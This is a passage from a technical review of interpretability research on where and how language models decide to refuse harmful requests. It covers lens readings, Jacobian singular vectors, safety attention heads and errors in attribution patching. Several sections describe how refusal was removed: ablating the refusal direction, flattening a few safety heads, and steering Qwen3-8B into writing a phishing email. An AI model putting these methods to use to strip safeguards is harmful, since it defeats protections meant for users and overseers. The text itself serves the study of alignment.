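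In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at this boundary without using the lens. They blended the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of names and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured where the stream lay on the line between its values for the two pure names. In early layers the stream moved smoothly along this line as the blend changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one end or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. A nonlinear step like this could make g·d jump. Blending a harmful and a harmless word in the same way might show where a model settles on one reading of a request, though that would locate harm recognition, not refusal.

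The finding most relevant to refusal comes from comparing a base model with the chat assistant that developers made from it through post-training. Gurnee and colleagues gave both models a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and reported that "all my pain is gone", then read the lens at the word "is". When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the top words for the post-trained model included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At a normal dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safely" and "safe". The base model's top words at both doses were words such as "pain" and "feels".

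The same pattern appeared in small sets of similar prompts. Both models eventually gave similar replies, but the base model tended to represent the relevant concerns only once its reply had started. Post-training therefore seems to make the model assess danger while it is still reading, so a measurement at the last token of the prompt can come too late to show where the assessment began. This assessment is harm recognition rather than a decision to refuse, since a user describing an overdose has not asked for anything the model should refuse.

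### Lens readings and behaviour in six models

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used the lens to test how well six models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. For each prompt, they read the lens at the last token before the reply and took the 100 highest-ranked words at every layer. They counted how many of these words were on a fixed list of safety words, such as "unsafe", "illegal" and "cannot", and summed the counts across layers. They computed the lens's average from 100 texts, a tenth of the number in the original study.

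They measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they let the models answer the harmful prompts, then used a separate model to grade whether each answer was harmful and a text search to count refusals.

| Model | Separation | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
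|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training (SafeRL) | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0% | 0.9% |

The model without its refusal direction has the lowest separation and gives by far the most harmful answers, so separation and behaviour agree at the extremes. Among the four models with the highest separation, however, the scores differ by only 0.006, while the rate of harmful answers ranges from 2.2% to 34.5%. Gemma and Qwen3-8B separate the prompts equally well, but Gemma refuses much more often, including when it should not. The lens evidently does not capture how readily a model refuses once it has distinguished the prompts.

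The figures for the SafeRL model, which looks like the most striking exception, are doubtful. Its training penalized unnecessary refusals and rewarded answers that were both safe and helpful, so it responds to harmful prompts by first explaining that the request is illegal and then offering an alternative. The text search does not count this as a refusal, and Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the grader treated some of these long replies as harmful. Qwen3-1.7B is a better example of recognition without refusal. It separates the prompts fairly well, yet a fifth of its answers to the harmful ones are harmful.

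In the model without a refusal direction, the average count of safety words on harmful prompts was about 19, down from 442 in the ordinary Qwen3-4B. On harmless prompts, it fell from 72 to 19. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the edited model has lost much of its ability to recognize danger. But their word list mixes descriptions of danger with words used to refuse, such as "cannot" and "apologize", and removing the refusal direction could suppress the refusal words directly. The edited model may still recognize harm but be less likely to express it, since Zhao and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues found that models can represent harm separately from refusal. Scoring the two groups of words separately would help to show whether it does.

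Compressing the weights to 4 bits each allows a comparison within each model. In Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced the separation from 0.895 to about 0.854. The share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%, although one would expect it to rise if separation controlled behaviour. In the model without a refusal direction, compression raised the separation by 0.086 and harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, but counted refusals stayed at zero. These changes in behaviour are too small to show much more than that separation is a poor guide to small differences in refusal.

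Prosvirnin and colleagues also computed the separation at each layer. In every model except the one without a refusal direction, it stayed near 0.5 in the early layers, then rose sharply and remained between about 0.9 and 0.98. They called a layer important if its separation differed from 0.5 by more than 0.2.

| Model | Important layers | Layer with the highest separation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 41 | 25 |
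| Qwen3-8B | 19 of 35 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 of 35 | 26 |
| SafeRL | 18 of 35 | 21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 27 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 2 of 35 | 4 |

A set that contains more than half of a model's layers barely narrows down where the model decides to refuse. The sharp rise is more interesting because it could mark the layer where a signal reaches the last token. It could also mark the layer where the lens starts to work, since the lens gives noisy readings in early layers whatever the prompt. The probes in the last section reached 95% accuracy by layers 4 to 8, which suggests that the lens is at least partly responsible for the late start.

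Prosvirnin and colleagues describe these layer sets as correlational, and one of their remarks counts against treating them as causes. They write that restoring the original weights in a few layers of a compressed model noticeably changed its behaviour. They picked those layers using the refusal direction, regardless of whether the lens marked them as important. If layers outside the important set can change refusal, the set is a poor guide to where to intervene. But the remark is weak evidence, because they do not say which layers they restored, in which model, or how much the behaviour changed. They list causal tests of the layers as future work.

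### Amplification of the refusal direction

Mosafer's amplification score, introduced in the section on spectra, takes the refusal direction as input and measures how strongly an averaged Jacobian maps it to changes in the logits, compared with a typical random direction. This is more specific than a spectrum, but it counts changes in the logits of all words, so a layer can score highly because the refusal direction affects words unrelated to refusal. Replacing the full unembedding with the gradient of the refusal score would fix this.

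There is another difficulty, which follows from the g·d argument. In an exactly linear model, the harmful-minus-harmless difference has the same total effect on the logits from every layer. Call the size of that effect C. Mosafer scales the difference to length 1 before measuring, so the amplification at layer ℓ becomes

A_ℓ = C / (|d_ℓ| × m_ℓ),

where |d_ℓ| is the original length of the difference and m_ℓ is the effect of a typical random direction of length 1. Suppose that C is 16, that the difference has length 2 at layer 10 and 8 at layer 20, and that m is 4 and 1.6 respectively. Amplification is then 2 at layer 10 and 1.25 at layer 20, although the difference has exactly the same effect on the output from both. To the extent that real models behave linearly, a peak in amplification shows where the difference is short or where random directions have little effect.

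Strong amplification is also common among directions that have nothing to do with refusal. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP responds to the lens directions of vocabulary words. In the middle layers, the response was up to about ten times as large as for random directions. Mosafer used a different measure, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the result shows that random directions are a weak baseline. A fairer test would compare the refusal direction with directions for other meaningful contrasts, such as questions about sport versus questions about cooking.

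Mosafer checked whether the layers with high amplification were also those where the lens best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and mostly they weren't. Across layers, the correlation between amplification and separation was between 0.11 and 0.29 in three of the four chat models and −0.03 in the other.

### Training a model to refuse

Mosafer also trained the four base models to refuse, which tests whether lens separation and refusal rise together. The training used direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. In each of the 2,424 training pairs, the favoured answer was a refusal and the other complied.

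| Base model | Refusals before → after | Separation before → after | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0% → 64% | 0.668 → 0.758 | 3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 2% → 64% | 0.489 → 0.513 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5% → 96% | 0.728 → 0.541 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 99% | 0.537 → 0.634 | 1 |

Refusals rose sharply in all four models without a matching rise in separation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, refusals went from 5% to 96% while separation fell from 0.728 to 0.541, close to chance. Mosafer takes this to mean that a model can learn to refuse without its recognition of danger becoming easier to read with the lens. The fall comes from a single training run and is sensitive to the choice of safety words, so the experiment needs repeating. The small rise in the 360-million-parameter model is well within the variation between training runs.

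A simpler possible explanation for the fall in separation is that the model learned to refuse nearly everything. The training pairs would encourage this, because the favoured answer was always a refusal. Refusal words would then appear in the lens on both harmless and harmful prompts, and separation would drop even if the model recognized danger as well as before. Measuring how often the trained model refuses harmless requests would distinguish the two explanations.

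The developers' chat versions show a similarly mixed pattern. In the three smaller pairs, the chat model separated the prompts less well than the base model, though in one the difference was negligible. The chat model did better in the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, at 0.790 against 0.530, and in a pair of Gemma models with 9 billion parameters, at 0.965 against 0.582. The effect that Gurnee and colleagues saw in a much larger model may therefore be weak or absent in small ones. A linear probe separated the prompts almost perfectly in all ten base and chat models on which Mosafer tried it. Differences in style between the two prompt collections may have helped the probe, but low separation under the lens doesn't mean that the model has no information about harm.

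Mosafer changed only the query and value matrices of the attention steps, which help determine where each head attends and what it copies, and produced refusal rates of up to 99% with the MLPs untouched. In the weight transplants from the last section, *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that transplanted MLP weights produced far more refusals than transplanted attention weights. That result shows where ordinary safety training made its changes in those models, without establishing that refusal has to come from changes to the MLPs.

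### Testing whether amplification predicts anything

Mosafer's steering experiment, described in the section on spectra, is the only direct check on the amplification score. In the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, the effect of steering correlated with amplification across layers at −0.47. Mosafer measured this effect on the lens's readings, so the experiment does not show whether amplification predicts control over refusal.

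The location of the peak is also uncertain. Mosafer reports it at layer 13 of this model in the main results but at layer 16 in the steering experiment. The main results give the most common peak across several fits of the lens, so the layer 16 figure may come from a single fit. If so, refitting the lens on the same model can move the peak by three layers, which would make the peak hard to use for locating refusal even if amplification did predict causal effects.

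### Steering with singular vectors

The best evidence that a Jacobian's singular vectors can be related to refusal comes from using them to control a model. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), Ayyub and Strand computed the directions at one layer that have the largest effect on a later layer, then added them to the model's activations.

Writing out each Jacobian would take a lot of compute, so they used power iteration. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part along a singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the most amplified direction soon dominates. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, five rounds increase the first direction's share relative to the second by a factor of (9/4)⁵, or about 58. Finding the leading directions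 for one pair of layers takes about as much compute as 15 passes through the model, which made it practical to map every pair.

In a longer write-up, *Power Steering*, Ayyub describes asking Qwen3-8B for a phishing email that appeared to come from a bank, a request the model normally refused. Adding the top singular vector from layer 5, 7, 11, 13, 14 or 16 could make it comply. Sometimes it wrote the whole email without a warning, and sometimes it added that the text was for educational purposes. The method used no harmless prompts or refusal labels. On this prompt at least, the directions that the network amplified most strongly at several depths could change whether it refused.

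This is a success for the spectral approach, and it generalizes to some extent. Vectors from that one prompt also overcame refusals in some categories of harmful request in AdvBench, a standard test set. Across seven tests of other behaviours on Qwen3-14B, Ayyub and Strand's singular vectors had a stronger effect than the more usual vectors, which are differences between average activations on contrasting prompts. The singular vectors did nearly as well as directions from a slower search that doesn't assume linearity.

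The size of a singular value was nevertheless an unreliable guide to what its vector would do. Ayyub found that the change in the model's next-word probabilities was a better one, and that lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed them most. One of the vectors that produced a complete phishing email ranked only fifth for its pair of layers. The gradient explains why. Let J have singular values σᵢ, with input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, and let g be the gradient of the refusal score at the later layer. A small step of size ε along vᵢ then changes the refusal score by

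ε × σᵢ × (uᵢ·g).

A direction with a singular value of 4 and an overlap of 0.1 with g changes the score by 0.4ε. One with a singular value of 2 and an overlap of 0.9 changes it by 1.8ε, more than four times as much. A spectrum contains only the singular values σᵢ, not the overlaps. Ayyub's result suggests that the most amplified directions can overlap substantially with g on a prompt the model refuses. Computing the overlaps directly for many prompts would show how often this happens.

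Even with the overlap, the method finds where one can control refusal, not necessarily where the model decides to refuse. For the phishing request, changes at any of at least six layers could turn the refusal into an answer. It is more likely that these layers all lie on the path by which the request affects the reply than that the model decides at each of them. A change at layer 5 becomes a different change by layer 16, so one can usually produce the same effect from an early layer as from a later one. This would also explain why the useful directions differ between source layers. For a single source layer, however, the top direction barely depends on where one measures the result. For layer 14, the directions with the greatest effect on layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

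The difference between controlling a refusal and deciding to refuse is clearer with a harmless prompt. Ayyub asked the model to write a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper to his estranged daughter, which it ordinarily did. Adding a singular vector from layer 13, ranked eleventh for its pair of layers, sometimes made it refuse. The model did not refuse in the unsteered run, so layer 13 cannot have been where it decided to refuse. The steering shows only that layers after 13 will produce a refusal given a suitable input.

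The layers that worked best for steering also differ from those that Nguyen and colleagues found with activation patching, but the two results are compatible. Singular vectors from the last third of Qwen3-8B generally had less effect than those from the middle of the network, whereas patching had its largest effects in late layers. Late in the network, the residual stream at the last position already contains the refusal signal, so replacing it changes the reply. But the direction that late layers amplify most may concern something else, such as exact wording.

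## Jacobians of attention heads

Within a layer, only attention heads can move information about harm from the words of a request to the position where the reply begins, so any refusal that depends on those words must involve at least one head. A head is simple enough to differentiate by hand, and the derivative shows which heads a Jacobian analysis will miss.

### The derivative of one head

Let xᵢ be the vector that a head reads at position i, which is the residual stream after normalization. To produce its output at position t, the head first computes a score for each position i up to t,

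e_ti = x_tᵀ W_QK xᵢ,

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices and the usual scaling. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights a_ti, which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum

o_t = Σᵢ a_ti W_OV xᵢ,

where W_OV combines the value and output matrices and converts what the head reads into what it writes.

Now add a small change δ to the vector x_s at an earlier position s. The content at that position changes, which adds a_ts W_OV δ to the output. The score e_ts also changes, by k_t·δ, where k_t = W_QKᵀ x_t. When that score rises by a small amount η, the weight a_ts rises by a_ts(1 − a_ts)η and every other weight a_ti falls by a_ti a_ts η. Together, these shifts in attention change the output by η a_ts(W_OV x_s − o_t). The Jacobian is therefore

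J_ts = a_ts W_OV + a_ts (W_OV x_s − o_t) k_tᵀ.

The first term, the value part, is the effect of the new content with the attention weights held fixed. The second, the pattern part, is the effect of the new weights. The pattern part is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one and, whatever δ is, can move the output only along W_OV x_s − o_t, the difference between the head's output if it attended to s alone and its current output. Do and Thai (2026) derive the same formula in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) arrives at the same split in a study of position bias.

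If the change is at position t itself, it also alters the query and therefore all the scores. This adds a third term, W_OV Σ_t W_QKᵀ, where Σ_t is the attention-weighted covariance of the vectors the head attends to. The term is zero if those vectors are all the same, because moving attention between identical vectors doesn't change the head's output. *Echo* (2026) proves that the term also vanishes when attention concentrates on one token.

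### A head with two tokens

Suppose a head at the last position can attend to two tokens: the marker that opens every prompt and the word "bomb". Each token's vector has two coordinates, h for danger and b for how well the token matches the head's query. The marker has h = 0 and b = 0, while "bomb" has h = 1. A token's score is its b, and the head writes 5h into a single refusal coordinate. Then W_OV is the row (5, 0), k_t is (0, 1), and the output is 5a, where a is the attention weight on "bomb".

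When b = 0, the two tokens have equal scores, so a is 0.5. The value part is 0.5 × (5, 0) = (2.5, 0). Attending to "bomb" alone would give an output of 5 instead of 2.5, so the pattern part is 0.5 × 2.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.25). The table shows the results for more extreme scores.

| Score of "bomb" | Attention weight | Output | Value part | Pattern part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
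| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 0.012 |

With a score of 6, nearly all the attention is on "bomb", so W_OV x_s and o_t are nearly equal and the pattern part of the Jacobian almost vanishes. The output still depends heavily on where the head attends, since dividing the attention evenly would halve the output. The Jacobian shows that the head passes on the danger of the word, but barely reflects that the head has to attend to the word to do so.

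With a score of −6, both parts are close to zero. This could be the same head on a jailbreak prompt whose wording draws attention to other tokens. Raising the score to 6 would increase the refusal signal by 4.98, but the pattern part predicts an increase of only 0.15. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight a becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/a), which is 6 here. Ablation on this prompt would also miss the head, because the head writes almost nothing. Finding it would require inserting the attention pattern from a plainly worded request.

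A large Jacobian can be equally misleading. Suppose W_OV multiplies every coordinate by 5 and the head attends to a single token. Then all the singular values of the value part are about 5, whether that token is "bomb", "cake" or a comma. If the token is the opening marker, the head writes the same thing in every prompt, because no earlier token can change the marker's vector. The Jacobian with respect to the marker is still as large as W_OV.

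### Whether the pattern part can be ignored

If the pattern part were always small, one could rank heads by a_ts W_OV alone, without computing derivatives. *AlphaToken* (2026) uses this approximation to choose which tokens to train a model on. It reports that for most pairs of tokens, either the attention weight is small or the earlier token's content is close to the head's output. However, the method by default covers only the last three layers and tokens up to 32 positions apart, and the check on token pairs leaves out the length of k_t, which multiplies the pattern part. A refusal may also depend on a few unusual pairs, such as the last position and the one dangerous word in the request, so a result about most pairs is only weak evidence that the approximation holds for refusals.

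Do and Thai found cases where the approximation fails badly. They ran four small models, one each from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on Wikipedia text and compared how small changes grew when the attention weights were frozen and when they were free to respond. In all four models, some changes shrank with frozen weights but grew with free ones. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional space in which every direction behaved this way. Such directions seem to be rare, however, since a random search found none before reaching its limit. It is not known whether a refusal direction is among them.

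How much attention weights matter also depends on the intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing them preserved 90% of the effect of replacing a whole activation, but part of the effect of replacing only a learned subspace came largely from changes in these weights. Cheng and colleagues' finding that refusal steering mostly still works when attention is frozen may therefore not apply to other interventions.

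### Ships and Sahara

Researchers have mostly looked for safety heads by ablating attention heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of ablation. Flattening makes a head attend equally to every token available to it. Shrinking keeps the attention weights but reduces the head's output to nearly zero.

Their Ships score measures how much ablating a head changes the model's prediction on one harmful request. If p is the probability of each possible next token before the ablation and p′ the probability after it, the score is

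Σ p log(p / p′),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Zhou and colleagues flattened the top-scoring head for each request, one out of 1,024, and counted harmful answers on three standard sets of requests. The average rate rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b. The score itself does not distinguish a shift towards compliance from any other change. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that a departure from them probably means compliance, but it could also mean nonsense.

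A second version of the score covers a whole set of requests. Zhou and colleagues stacked the top layer's activations into a matrix with one row per request and computed its leading left singular vectors, first in the original model and then with a head ablated. The score is the sum of the angles between the two sets of vectors. This singular value decomposition is easy to confuse with the spectrum of a Jacobian, but it involves no derivatives. For example, two requests with activations (3, 0) and (0, 1) give singular values of 3 and 1 even if the network is so saturated that small changes to its input have no effect. The left singular vectors describe how the requests relate to each other, so the score would be zero if ablating a head rotated every activation in the same way, even if the rotation turned every refusal into an answer.

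Sahara uses this score to build a group of heads. It ablates each head in turn, adds the one with the highest score to the group, and repeats with that head still ablated. Zhou and colleagues ran Sahara separately for each kind of ablation in Llama-2-7b-chat. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points, on two test sets.

| Heads ablated | Flattening, MaliciousInstruct | Flattening, JailbreakBench | Shrinking, MaliciousInstruct | Shrinking, JailbreakBench |
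|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63 | +58 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +68 | +65 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | +72 | +68 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | +70 | +62 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | +66 | +63 | +3 | 0 |

Flattening has the most effect when applied to three heads, because ablating more can make the model produce nonsense, which does not count as a harmful answer. Shrinking has almost no effect. The ten highest-scoring heads under flattening hardly overlap with the ten under shrinking.

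Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads found by flattening extract crucial information about safety. They suggest that shrinking fails because the model has redundant parts. But flattening replaces a head's normal output with an average over the whole prompt, which the later layers may never have encountered. Flattening a head that normally outputs very little could therefore disrupt refusal even if the head never contributed to it. Shrinking the output of the heads found by flattening would help separate the two explanations. If the model still refuses, either the heads' normal output was unnecessary or other parts can replace it.

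In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues put the base model's attention weights into the chat model, which remained almost as safe as before. Safety training therefore seems to have changed little in the heads. This agrees with the weight transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, where MLPs mattered much more than attention. The result also means a head can be important for refusal even if refusal training didn't change it.

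### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by what they write. For each harmful prompt, they took every head's output o at the last token and computed

score = |o·r| / |r|,

where r is the refusal direction. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using 50 harmful prompts and up to 200 heads. The models have 1,024 heads each, except for Qwen2, which has 784.

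Ablating even a moderate number of heads substantially increased harmful answers. In one example, after 50 heads (about 5% of the total) were ablated, Llama-3 answered a request it had previously refused. Larger ablations are harder to interpret because, with 200 heads removed, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. 46% of Qwen's replies were apologies for not understanding the question, which a keyword search would count as refusals.

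The absolute value in the score is a weakness because a head that writes −3 along the refusal direction ranks as high as one that writes +3, although removing the first should make refusal more likely. Nguyen and colleagues found a head that worked against refusal in their Llama models. Yin and colleagues found that ablating the heads they identified as suppressing refusal could more than double their probe's refusal score.

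In Llama-2, the heads that ranked highest on every prompt were in layers 12 and 16 of 32, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the most important head in the same model was in layer 2. Huang and colleagues note the disagreement. It would arise if early heads gather information about harm and later heads write the refusal signal, because a projection onto r can detect only the writing. The studies' different ablations could also explain it.

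### Learned masks in SafeSeek

Both of these methods score heads one at a time. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a whole set of heads and neurons at once, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It multiplies the output of each head and neuron by a switch set to 0 or 1, and trains the switches by gradient descent on 100 examples, with a penalty that favours small sets. While all the switches are at 1, the gradient for a head's switch is the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the training loss, much as in attribution patching. Training then recomputes the gradient as switches turn off, so the final set can reflect how the heads and neurons work together.

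| Parts removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 64.2% |

The heads-only set contains 91 heads. Removing it damaged general knowledge more and affected refusal less than removing the neurons-only set. This suggests that a ranking restricted to heads would miss much of what controls refusal in this model. The comparison is imperfect because Yu and colleagues count any single output of a weight matrix as a neuron, so their neurons-only set may include parts of attention heads.

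They also tested whether a small circuit was sufficient for refusal by keeping only 0.3% of Llama's heads and 1.4% of its neurons. The remaining model gave no harmful answers. But a model that has lost nearly all its parts may be unable to write a harmful answer, so this result is weak evidence that the circuit produces proper refusals.

### What a Jacobian ranking and an ablation ranking would favour

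Four imagined heads show how the rankings can differ. Suppose that a prompt has 20 tokens and that only "bomb" carries any danger.

- **Detector.** It attends to "bomb" and adds 5 to the refusal score.
- **Opponent.** It attends to "bomb" and subtracts 5.
- **Copier.** It attends to "bomb" and copies everything at ten times the size, into coordinates that do not affect refusal.
- **Diverted head.** It attends to the opening marker, but would add 5 if it attended to "bomb".

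The Jacobian column below gives the largest singular value of the Jacobian with respect to "bomb". The attention weights are 0.9975 or 0.0025, as in the earlier example. The last two columns give the change in the refusal score.

| Head | Jacobian | Projection onto refusal direction | Shrinking | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 5.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 | −4.7 |
| Opponent | 5.0 | 5.0 | +5.0 | +4.7 |
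| Copier | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diverted head | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | +0.2 |

The Jacobian ranking puts the copier first, although it is irrelevant to refusal, and cannot separate the detector from the opponent. Multiplying the Jacobian by the gradient of the refusal score solves both problems, because the gradient is zero for the copier's output and the product's sign separates the detector from the opponent. Neither version finds the diverted head, and neither does shrinking, which would also miss a detector that has a backup. Flattening has only a faint effect on the diverted head, because "bomb" receives just a twentieth of the attention.

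Attribution patching usually differentiates with respect to a head's output, not its input. If the diverted head writes 0.01 on a jailbreak prompt and 4.99 on a plainly worded one, the estimate uses the difference of 4.98, which already includes the effect of the shift in attention. The head's own softmax therefore causes no error, though saturated heads in later layers still can. This makes the gradient at a head's output a better choice than the head's Jacobian for locating refusal.

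*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching, which estimates each head's effect from gradients, with full patching on a pattern task unrelated to refusal. For the individual heads of Llama-3.1-70B, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.983, and 19 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, perhaps because most heads have effects too small to order reliably.

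No published study appears to have compared a Jacobian ranking with an ablation ranking of the same heads for refusal. Nguyen and colleagues came close, but they ran exact patching only on the five heads that attribution patching had ranked highest. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected safety heads by averaging gradients along a path between two inputs. They built refusal vectors from these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used them to steer a reasoning model from the same family. Steering changed that model's rate of harmful answers from 45% to 21% in one direction and to 75% in the other. The output of the selected heads evidently affects refusal, but this does not show whether ablation would have selected the same heads.

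The missing comparison would take fairly little compute. For each head, one could multiply the gradient of the refusal score by the Jacobian from the request to the last position, keep the value and pattern parts separate, and compare both with the effects of shrinking and flattening. If saturation hides heads as it does in the two-token example, many of the heads that flattening identifies should have small pattern parts on harmful prompts.

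Huang and colleagues trained their four models on refusals while randomly dropping half of the heads. Afterwards, harmful answers rose much more slowly as they ablated the top-ranked heads, apparently because refusal had spread over more heads. This offers another test of a Jacobian ranking, which should also become less concentrated after this training if it tracks refusal.

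## Errors from linear approximation

A Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change in an activation, but replacing an activation from a harmful prompt with one from a harmless prompt is a large change. A gradient can be exact for tiny changes and still be nearly useless for predicting the effect of this replacement. The gate network and the saturated attention head showed how this can happen. Researchers have measured these errors in trained models, though not for refusal.

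### The error in attribution patching

Let a be the activation of one component, such as an attention head, on a harmful prompt, and let a + δ be its activation on a harmless one. Let M(a) be the refusal score as a function of this activation, with the rest of the run left alone. Taylor's theorem splits the true effect of the patch into

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here g is the gradient of M at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its error is the curvature term ½δᵀHδ plus the remainder.

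Suppose the refusal score is the logistic function σ(x) and a patch moves x from 6 to −6. The score falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so a linear approximation gives a change of −0.030. Adding the second-order term, −0.177, brings the estimate to −0.206, about a fifth of the true change.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a way to detect such failures without running the patch. Their reliability score is

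|δᵀHδ| / (2 |g·δ|),

the size of the first neglected term relative to the estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that curvature could change its size or even its sign. For the logistic gate the score is about 6, so it flags the failure, even though adding the curvature term doesn't repair it.

The score can also miss a failure. The MLPs in Llama 3.1 use the Swish function, x·σ(x), which is almost a straight line for large positive inputs and almost flat for large negative ones. Moving x from 6 to −6 lowers Swish by exactly 6, but the gradient at 6 predicts a drop of 12.1. The reliability score is only 0.06 because Swish has so little curvature at 6.

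### Curvature from later layers

Earlier corrections to attribution patching were based on the nonlinearity of the patched component. In three model families, Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole network downstream. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%, larger than with no correction.

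Examining a head alone is therefore not enough to tell whether its gradient is reliable. The head's own attention may be far from saturated, but the head may feed a switch ten layers later that is fully on.

Zhang and Wang instead compute the downstream curvature directly. They take the gradient g, compute its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result. This gives the vector Hδ without forming the full matrix H, and takes about three times as long as attribution patching. The remaining error is the Taylor remainder, which grows at most with the cube of the length of δ if the curvature changes smoothly.

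For large changes, they divide the move into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and add up the results. This shrinks their bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². The table shows the effect for the logistic gate. The last estimate in the table uses integrated gradients, which needs only first derivatives.

| Method | Predicted change in the score |
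|---|---|
| Gradient alone | −0.030 |
| Gradient and curvature, one step | −0.206 |
| Gradient and curvature, two steps | −1.559 |
| Gradient and curvature, five steps | −0.991 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | −0.995 |
| True effect | −0.995 |

Two steps overshoot because the second starts at x = 0, where the gate is steepest, and uses that slope all the way to −6.

### Integrated gradients

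Integrated gradients average the gradient over many points on the straight line from a to a + δ, then multiply the average by δ. With enough points this gives the exact effect of the patch, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

Applying integrated gradients to each head separately takes more compute than patching every head directly, which gives the exact measurement that integrated gradients approximate. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for each of their tasks. Direct patching requires only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

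A version that needs less compute moves all the components along their lines at the same time, so a few passes cover the whole model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a fix for activations where the gradient is close to zero. Cheng and colleagues used it to find the connections that carry refusal steering.

When all components move together, each component's score includes its interactions with the others. In the backup network, patching either detector alone has no effect on refusal. On the joint path, both detectors fade together, and the slope for each rises from 0 to 5 as the other disappears. Each therefore gets a score of −2.5, and together they account for the full drop of 5. Zhang and Wang correctly object that such scores do not measure a component's isolated effect. But refusal seems to have redundant parts, and a method that gives backups nonzero scores may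 be more useful for finding them than an exact patch of one component.

### Errors in trained models

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it had to choose an end date for a war that was later than the start date, and in a third it completed factual statements. The researchers changed each prompt by swapping a name or replacing one token, and compared the estimates with exact patching. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

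| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, one step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dates | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

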